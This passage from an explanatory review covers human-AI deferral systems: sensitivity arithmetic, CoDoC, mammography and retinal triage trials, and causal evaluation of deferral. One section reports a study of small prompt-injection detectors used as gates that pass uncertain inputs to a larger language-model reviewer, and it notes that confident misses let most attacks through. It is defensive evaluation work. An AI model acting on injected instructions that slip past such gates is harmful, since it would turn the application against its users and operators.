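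Chow's rule assigns every referral the same penalty, but a referral does more harm when it joins a long queue and delays the cases behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore lets the penalty for deferring depend on how busy the experts are. A system built this way would accept more cases at busy times, including some positives that it misclassifies as negative and would have deferred on a quiet day. Its error rate on accepted cases would then vary with the workload, so an evaluator would need to measure it at both busy and quiet times.

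There is little direct evidence on fatigue among people who review deferred cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) presents a deferral method that accounts for tired reviewers, but it assumes the link between fatigue and wrong labels rather than measuring it. In the galaxy experiment, accuracy did not decline over the 150 images, but the session was too short to show much about a full working day.

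### What to tell the reviewer

A system can send the reviewer only the case, or it can add that the classifier deferred, what it would have predicted, how confident it was, or the evidence behind its prediction and confidence. Small changes to this information may affect how well the reviewer performs. *The message matters* reports that changing the yes-or-no recommendations of cancer-detection software affects how many cancers people find when cancers are rare.

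Jain and colleagues compared ten versions of the information shown to raters checking low-confidence sentences. Without help, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than those without help when the AI was wrong, so there was no clear net gain.

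In a later round, the quotations no longer helped raters with the low-confidence sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. By then the pool of raters had gained practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%.

Agarwal and colleagues found that showing reviewers the AI's estimate made almost no difference to accuracy. Their system decided the statements it was confident about and sent the rest to people. Overall accuracy was 74.9% when people saw the estimate and 74.7% when they did not, a difference chance could easily explain. An estimate near 50% gives a reviewer little information, but it may encourage effort. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%.

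Xu and colleagues found that showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy on low-confidence questions from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. Another approach split each question into parts and gave people the parts the AI was unsure about. This helped with some tasks but not with detecting deception.

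In these studies, the AI's answers helped when the AI was more accurate than the reviewers on the deferred cases, as in the study by Xu and colleagues. The answers gave no clear benefit, or did harm, when the reviewers were more accurate. This pattern is tentative because the tasks, participants and displays all differed.

Accuracy alone is also a poor guide to whether reviewers should see the forced prediction. In the running example, the forced predictions are right on 81% of deferred cases but wrong on 100 of the 180 deferred positives. In the wildlife study, seeing a correct prediction without a deferral note raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. If those effects applied equally to positives and negatives here, showing the predictions would prevent about 54 false alarms but cause about five more misses. Reviewers would be more accurate overall,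 but if a miss did 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, as assumed earlier, showing the predictions would do more harm than good.

Having reviewers record their own decision before they see the prediction may reduce over-reliance on AI, as it did in earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues. *Too Much of the Same* suggests warning reviewers that the deferred cases may be unevenly split between classes, but its experiment did not test such a warning.

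## The error rate of classifier and reviewer together

System sensitivity is the share of all positives that either the classifier or the reviewer catches. It includes both because a patient with an undetected cancer is no better off if the radiologist missed it than if the software did. To calculate it, an evaluator has to know how well the reviewer does on the deferred cases.

### When the system beats its parts

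The system catches a positive if the classifier accepts and flags it, or if the classifier defers it and the reviewer flags it. If the reviewer catches a share r of the deferred positives in the running example, then

system sensitivity = (300 + 180r) / 500.

| Share of deferred positives the reviewer catches | Positives missed by the classifier | Positives missed by the reviewer | System sensitivity |
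|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 96% |
| 80% | 20 | 36 | 88.8% |
| 60% | 20 | 72 | 81.6% |

Even a perfect reviewer cannot raise sensitivity above 96%, because the reviewer never sees the 20 positives that the classifier clears. If the classifier were forced to predict the 180 deferred positives, it would catch 80 of them, so deferral lowers sensitivity if the reviewer catches fewer than 80 (44%).

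The other natural comparison is with a reviewer who reads all 10,000 cases. Let a be the share of the 320 accepted positives that this reviewer would catch. The numbers of positives caught are then

reviewer alone: 320a + 180r

classifier and reviewer: 300 + 180r.

The term 180r appears in both lines and cancels. The system catches more positives than the reviewer alone if 300 is greater than 320a, or equivalently if a is below 93.75%. In general, the classifier has to catch more of the positives it accepts than the reviewer would. The reviewer's skill on the deferred cases greatly affects how many positives the system misses, but it doesn't affect whether the system misses fewer than the reviewer alone.

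Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of the deferred positives and 90% of the accepted ones, which are easier. The reviewer alone then has a sensitivity of 86.4%, the classifier alone has 76%, and the two together reach 88.8%. If the reviewer instead caught 95% of the accepted positives, the reviewer alone would reach 89.6%, slightly more than the two together.

A classifier and reviewer together can therefore do better than the reviewer alone, even when the reviewer is better than the classifier overall. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for software that clears some mammograms, flags others and leaves the rest to a radiologist. In its projections from mammography data, the combination could do better than the radiologist alone even where the software was no better overall.

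The cancellation works only if the reviewer treats a deferred case the same way in both arrangements, and *Too Much of the Same* challenges that assumption. If r were 11 percentage points lower after a deferral, as the rate of needed treatment was in the hospital experiment described earlier, the system would beat the reviewer alone only if a were below about 88%.

### False alarms, review load and total cost

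The same reasoning applies to false alarms. The classifier raises 200 among the 7,680 accepted negatives, a rate of 2.6%. The system therefore raises fewer false alarms than the reviewer alone if the reviewer would wrongly flag more than 2.6% of those cases. If the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of the 1,820 deferred negatives, that adds 91 false alarms, for a total of 291 and a system specificity of 1 − 291 / 9,500 = 96.9%.

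The table uses the earlier costs of 100 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review. The imperfect reviewers wrongly flag 5% of deferred negatives. The reviewer who reads everything catches 95% of the accepted positives and 80% of the deferred ones, and wrongly flags 2% of the accepted negatives.

| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | Reviews | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 120 | 480 | 0 | 1.25 |
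| System, perfect reviewer | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.32 |
| System, reviewer catches 80% | 56 | 291 | 2,000 | 0.69 |
| System, reviewer catches 60% | 92 | 291 | 2,000 | 1.05 |
| Reviewer reads everything | 52 | 245 | 10,000 | 1.04 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 9,500 | 0 | 0.95 |

The reviewer who reads everything misses four fewer positives than the system with an 80% reviewer, but needs 8,000 more reviews. The extra reviews would be worthwhile only if a miss cost more than about 1,000, which is higher than the cost assumed here.

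In the last row, flagging every case without review costs less than using the system with the weaker reviewer, which suggests that the system defers or clears cases it should flag.

Chow's rule assumed a reviewer who makes no mistakes, and with these costs it deferred every case with a probability of being positive between 0.5% and 50%. An imperfect reviewer makes that range much narrower. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives, whatever the classifier's probability p. The expected cost of deferring a case is then

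0.5 + 100 × 0.2p + 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.55 + 19.95p.

The expected loss is still 100p for clearing a case and 1 − p for flagging it, so deferring is the best choice only when p is between about 0.7% and 2.1%. Flagging a case with a 10% chance of being positive has an expected loss of 0.9. Deferring it has an expected loss of about 2.5, mostly because the reviewer misses one in five positives. With a reviewer who catches 60% of positives, the range shrinks to between 0.9% and 1.1%, and deferral is hardly ever worthwhile.

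These ranges depend heavily on assigning a false alarm a loss of only 1. If each flag led to surgery instead of a second scan, far more cases would be worth reviewing. But a developer who sets thresholds for a perfect reviewer and then uses a real one will probably defer too many cases that the system should flag.

### Learning when the reviewer is likelier to be right

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that if all errors are equally serious and reviews are free, the best rule is to defer a case when the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's confidence in its best label. A person can outperform even an ideal model if they have information the model lacks, such as a patient's history.

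Muric and Minton found in simulations that each additional review brings less benefit once people have checked the most ambiguous cases. Their simulated reviewer was perfect, so the benefit never fell below zero. But if a reviewer is right 90% of the time, reviewing cases on which the classifier is 95% sure will introduce more errors than it removes.

Researchers call the attempt to learn such a rule from data "learning to defer". An influential medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google researchers and their collaborators published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. The preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), describes an add-on that leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the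 true diagnosis for each past case.

CoDoC uses these to estimate an advantage function, which compares the clinician with the AI at every possible score. A weight chosen in advance sets the relative importance of sensitivity and specificity. CoDoC defers cases with scores at which the clinician has the advantage. Few past cases have any particular score, so the method smooths the estimates across neighboring scores. With large datasets, this worked about as well as searching directly for the best thresholds, but with fewer than about 1,000 cases it worked better.

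In a test on mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC deferred some cases to the usual process of two readers plus arbitration. Sensitivity was 68.3%, compared with 67.6% when people read every case, and specificity was 96.9%, compared with 96.1%. The number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case.

The results for tuberculosis were less favorable. Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial systems that read chest X-rays, together with radiologists in Bangladesh. CoDoC improved three of the systems but not the two most accurate. The researchers then checked whether any rule based on the AI's score could have helped those two, by letting CoDoC train on the test data and defer cases in up to ten separate score ranges. Even then, it gained almost nothing because the radiologists had too little to add at any score, which more training data would not have changed.

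All these results come from simulations that combine scores and opinions from past cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, note that nobody had tried CoDoC in a working clinic. The simulations therefore can't show whether clinicians would decide differently if they knew that the software had deferred.

### Clearing cases without review

Some systems only clear cases and never flag one without a person. The reviewer decides everything that the software does not clear, so the system catches a positive only if the software passes it on and the reviewer then recognizes it. *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (2022) calculates the sensitivity of such a system as a product:

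system sensitivity = reviewer's sensitivity × share of the reviewer's true positives that the software passes on.

If the reviewer behaves the same way with and without the software, adding the software cannot raise sensitivity or lower specificity. Any positive case the software clears is missed, even if the reviewer would have caught it. Clearing a negative case can prevent a false alarm by the reviewer but cannot create one.

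Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, tested a system of this kind on 6,904 photographs from a hospital in Seoul. Three retina specialists had read every photograph without AI. The researchers then simulated a workflow in which commercial software cleared the images it classified as negative, and they used a specialist's original reading for the rest. They judged each specialist against the other two and left out images on which those two disagreed.

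| | Diabetic retinopathy | Retinal vein occlusion | Age-related macular degeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images still needing review | 7.3–8.0% | 11.7–11.9% | 13.5–16.8% |
| Sensitivity, specialist alone | 91.7% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| Sensitivity with software | 88.4% | 98.1% | 84.5% |
| Specificity, specialist alone | 99.6% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| Specificity with software | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| Agreed positives cleared by the software (derived) | 15 of 417 | 0 of 305 | 8 of 552 |

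The losses of sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy and macular degeneration were statistically significant and appeared for all three specialists. These results count as only one confirmation, because this method gives every specialist the same set of true positives, the images that all three called positive. For diabetic retinopathy, the whole loss comes from the same 15 photographs.

The developers set the software's threshold on other data to reach a sensitivity of 99%. On the images that all three specialists considered positive for diabetic retinopathy, the software's sensitivity was 96.4% (derived). A stricter threshold, targeting 99.5%, cut the loss of sensitivity from about three percentage points to one and raised the review load to only 8–9%. For macular degeneration, the stricter threshold sent 18–22% of images to review but recovered little sensitivity.

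Park and colleagues also looked at 12 images that the software had cleared of all three diseases although at least one was present. Some showed subtle disease, but others showed advanced disease or scars from earlier laser treatment. Park and colleagues suggest sending cleared images with borderline scores to a specialist. That would help with missed cases like these only if the software gave them borderline scores.

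The simulation has two weaknesses that probably favor the software. It excluded images on which the specialists disagreed (6–12% of the macular degeneration images), and ambiguous images are more likely to need review. It also relied on readings made without AI. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) calls this the assumption of consistent behavior and treats it as the key assumption in such simulations.

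Even when review load and error rate are both low, the classifier can miss a large share of positives if positives are rare. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. The share of X-rays sorted without a radiologist ranged from 15% to 99.8%. In the study with the highest share, the software made 1,015 errors on just over a million X-rays, an error rate of 0.1% (derived). But 1,011 of those errors were misses, so the software missed a third of the 3,033 abnormal X-rays.

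### Confident misses

Mammography software sometimes labels a cancer as normal with high confidence. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined software that scores exams from 1 to 10, using a sample chosen to include many cancers. Of 1,254 cancers, 26 had the lowest score. If only exams with middle scores were deferred, a radiologist would not see those 26.

However, radiologists had found only 3 of the 26 cancers at screening. The other 23 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a negative exam. Letting the software clear every exam with a score of 1 would have reduced the reading in this sample by 22% and missed the three cancers that the radiologists caught. A confident miss always lowers the system's sensitivity, but it counts against the software in a comparison with the reviewer only if the reviewer would have caught the cancer.

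Confident misses were much more common in a study of prompt injection, an attack in which text from an untrusted source contains instructions meant to redirect an AI application. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested three small detectors as gates that allow an input, block it or send it to a reviewer. Two were versions of Llama Prompt Guard 2, with 22 million and 86 million parameters, and the third was Jev, a commercial model trained to give reliable probabilities. The reviewer was a larger language model, GPT-5.5.

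The test set had 47,611 inputs, of which 41,981 were attacks. Lan and colleagues sent inputs to the reviewer, starting with the most uncertain, until the gate and reviewer together missed at most 1% of attacks.

| Gate | Attacks missed by the gate alone | Inputs sent to the reviewer | Harmless inputs blocked by the system | Minimum share to send with a perfect ranking (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
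| Prompt Guard, 86 million | 93.2% | 91.9% | 40.6% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard, 22 million | 90.8% | 92.5% | 43.7% | 79% |
| Jev | 64.9% | 92.6% | 45.8% | 56% |

The larger Prompt Guard gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of only 0.0107. Because it classified them as harmless with such high confidence, they were among the last inputs sent to the reviewer. Temperature scaling raised the average to 0.29 but didn't change the order of the inputs, so the system still had to send just as many to the reviewer to catch these attacks.

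Overconfidence explains only part of the review load, as the last column shows. The larger Prompt Guard missed 39,119 attacks, and the 1% target allows only 419. Even if the gate had ranked all its misses first and the reviewer had caught every one, 38,700 inputs would have needed review, or 81% of the total. Most of this gate's review load comes from its own wrong labels on a test set that is mostly attacks. The ranking matters more for Jev, which could have met the target by sending 56% of inputs to review under the same assumptions but had to send 93%.

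The reviewer's settings explain many of the false alarms. Lan and colleagues chose a threshold at which GPT-5.5 missed no attacks in a calibration sample, but at that threshold it also flagged 98.6% of the sample's harmless inputs. Sending an input to such a reviewer is much like blocking it. The gates also saved little time. The Prompt Guard models took about 0.04 seconds per input and GPT-5.5 took 3.9 seconds, but because over 90% of inputs went to the reviewer, the combined average was still at least 3.7 seconds.

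The result does not show how many messages an ordinary chatbot would have to escalate, because attacks made up 88% of the test set, and 86% of those attacks came from a single benchmark (derived). Most messages in normal traffic are harmless, so the review load would depend mainly on how often the gates are unsure about harmless messages. Lan and colleagues give no confidence intervals and warn against interpreting the small differences between gates. They found the 1% point using the test data, so a threshold fixed beforehand might have missed the target.

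The costs in the study are equally specific to its mix of inputs. With the error costs from the running example, the three systems have an average cost of between 1.35 and 1.39 per input. Blocking every input unread would have an average cost of 0.12 (derived), because only 12% of inputs were harmless and each false alarm costs 1. Blocking everything would make the application useless, but a cost of 1 per false alarm does not reflect that when so few inputs are harmless.

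### Routing by risk in the Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence on a complete system comes from a randomized trial in Sweden, though the trial did not test deferral by uncertainty. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women in the trial, which assigned them to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. The AI scored each exam for risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read exams with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk. The radiologists also saw what the software had detected.

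If exams were deferred by uncertainty, those the software rated almost certainly cancerous or almost certainly normal would need no review. In Sweden, two readers reviewed those rated cancerous and one reviewed those rated normal. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of exams went to a single reader. No exam was an accepted case in the sense used here, so a radiologist could still catch the software's confident misses.

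The trial also dealt with unverified negatives by following the women and counting interval cancers, including those diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

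*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports the detection rates and a 44.2% reduction in screen-reading workload. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%.

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. If only the interval cancers had changed, sensitivity would have risen to about 76% (derived). Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced later, and some might never have caused harm.

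Unlike the retinal simulation, the trial measured what radiologists did when using the software. But the AI group differed from the control group in both routing and detection support, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. It also does not support leaving any exam unread.

### Estimating the effect of deferral

Most organizations cannot run a trial with 100,000 people. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows what an evaluator can learn from a system's records instead. It treats deferral as an intervention whose effect is the difference between the reviewer's result and the classifier's on the same case.

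If the system logs its forced predictions, an evaluator can calculate the average effect of deferral on accuracy in the deferred cases by subtracting the classifier's accuracy on them from the reviewer's. In the running example, a reviewer who catches 80% of the deferred positives and wrongly flags 5% of the deferred negatives is right on 93.7% of deferred cases, while the forced predictions are right on 81%, so deferral raises accuracy on those cases by 12.7 percentage points. Accuracy over all cases rises by only 2.5 points, because 80% of them are not deferred. The effect can also be calculated for deferred positives alone, where the reviewer catches 80% and the classifier 44%, a gain of 36 points.

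Palomba and colleagues applied this to several deferral methods on five datasets, one of them synthetic. At 90% coverage, with the best method for each dataset, letting people decide the deferred cases raised accuracy on them by about 27 points for small photographs and 30 points for hate speech. For galaxy images, deferring more than 30% of the cases made the results worse.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. On chest X-rays, the effect of deferral reached 26 points for men but was smaller and not statistically significant for women. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral helped men and not women. A nonsignificant result in a smaller sample does not establish that deferral failed to help women, but the difference would be worth checking before anyone used the system.

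If the forced predictions are hidden, the evaluator can compare cases just above and just below the referral threshold. This is a regression discontinuity design, which economists use to study programs with an eligibility cutoff. Suppose the classifier is right on 85% of the cases it barely accepts, and the reviewer is right on 92% of those it barely defers. If the two sets of cases are otherwise alike, deferral raises accuracy at the threshold by 7 percentage points, and deferring slightly more cases should help. If the reviewer is less accurate than the classifier at the threshold, the system is deferring too many cases.

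This design works with a fixed threshold, for which the method of Choe and colleagues has no guarantee. But the design estimates the effect only at the threshold, not for cases far below it. It also assumes that both the classifier's and the reviewer's accuracy would change smoothly across the threshold, which an evaluator can sometimes disprove but never confirm. Finally, it needs many cases close to the threshold. Most of the estimates that Palomba and colleagues obtained from real datasets were not statistically significant, and an estimate for rare positives alone would need far more data.
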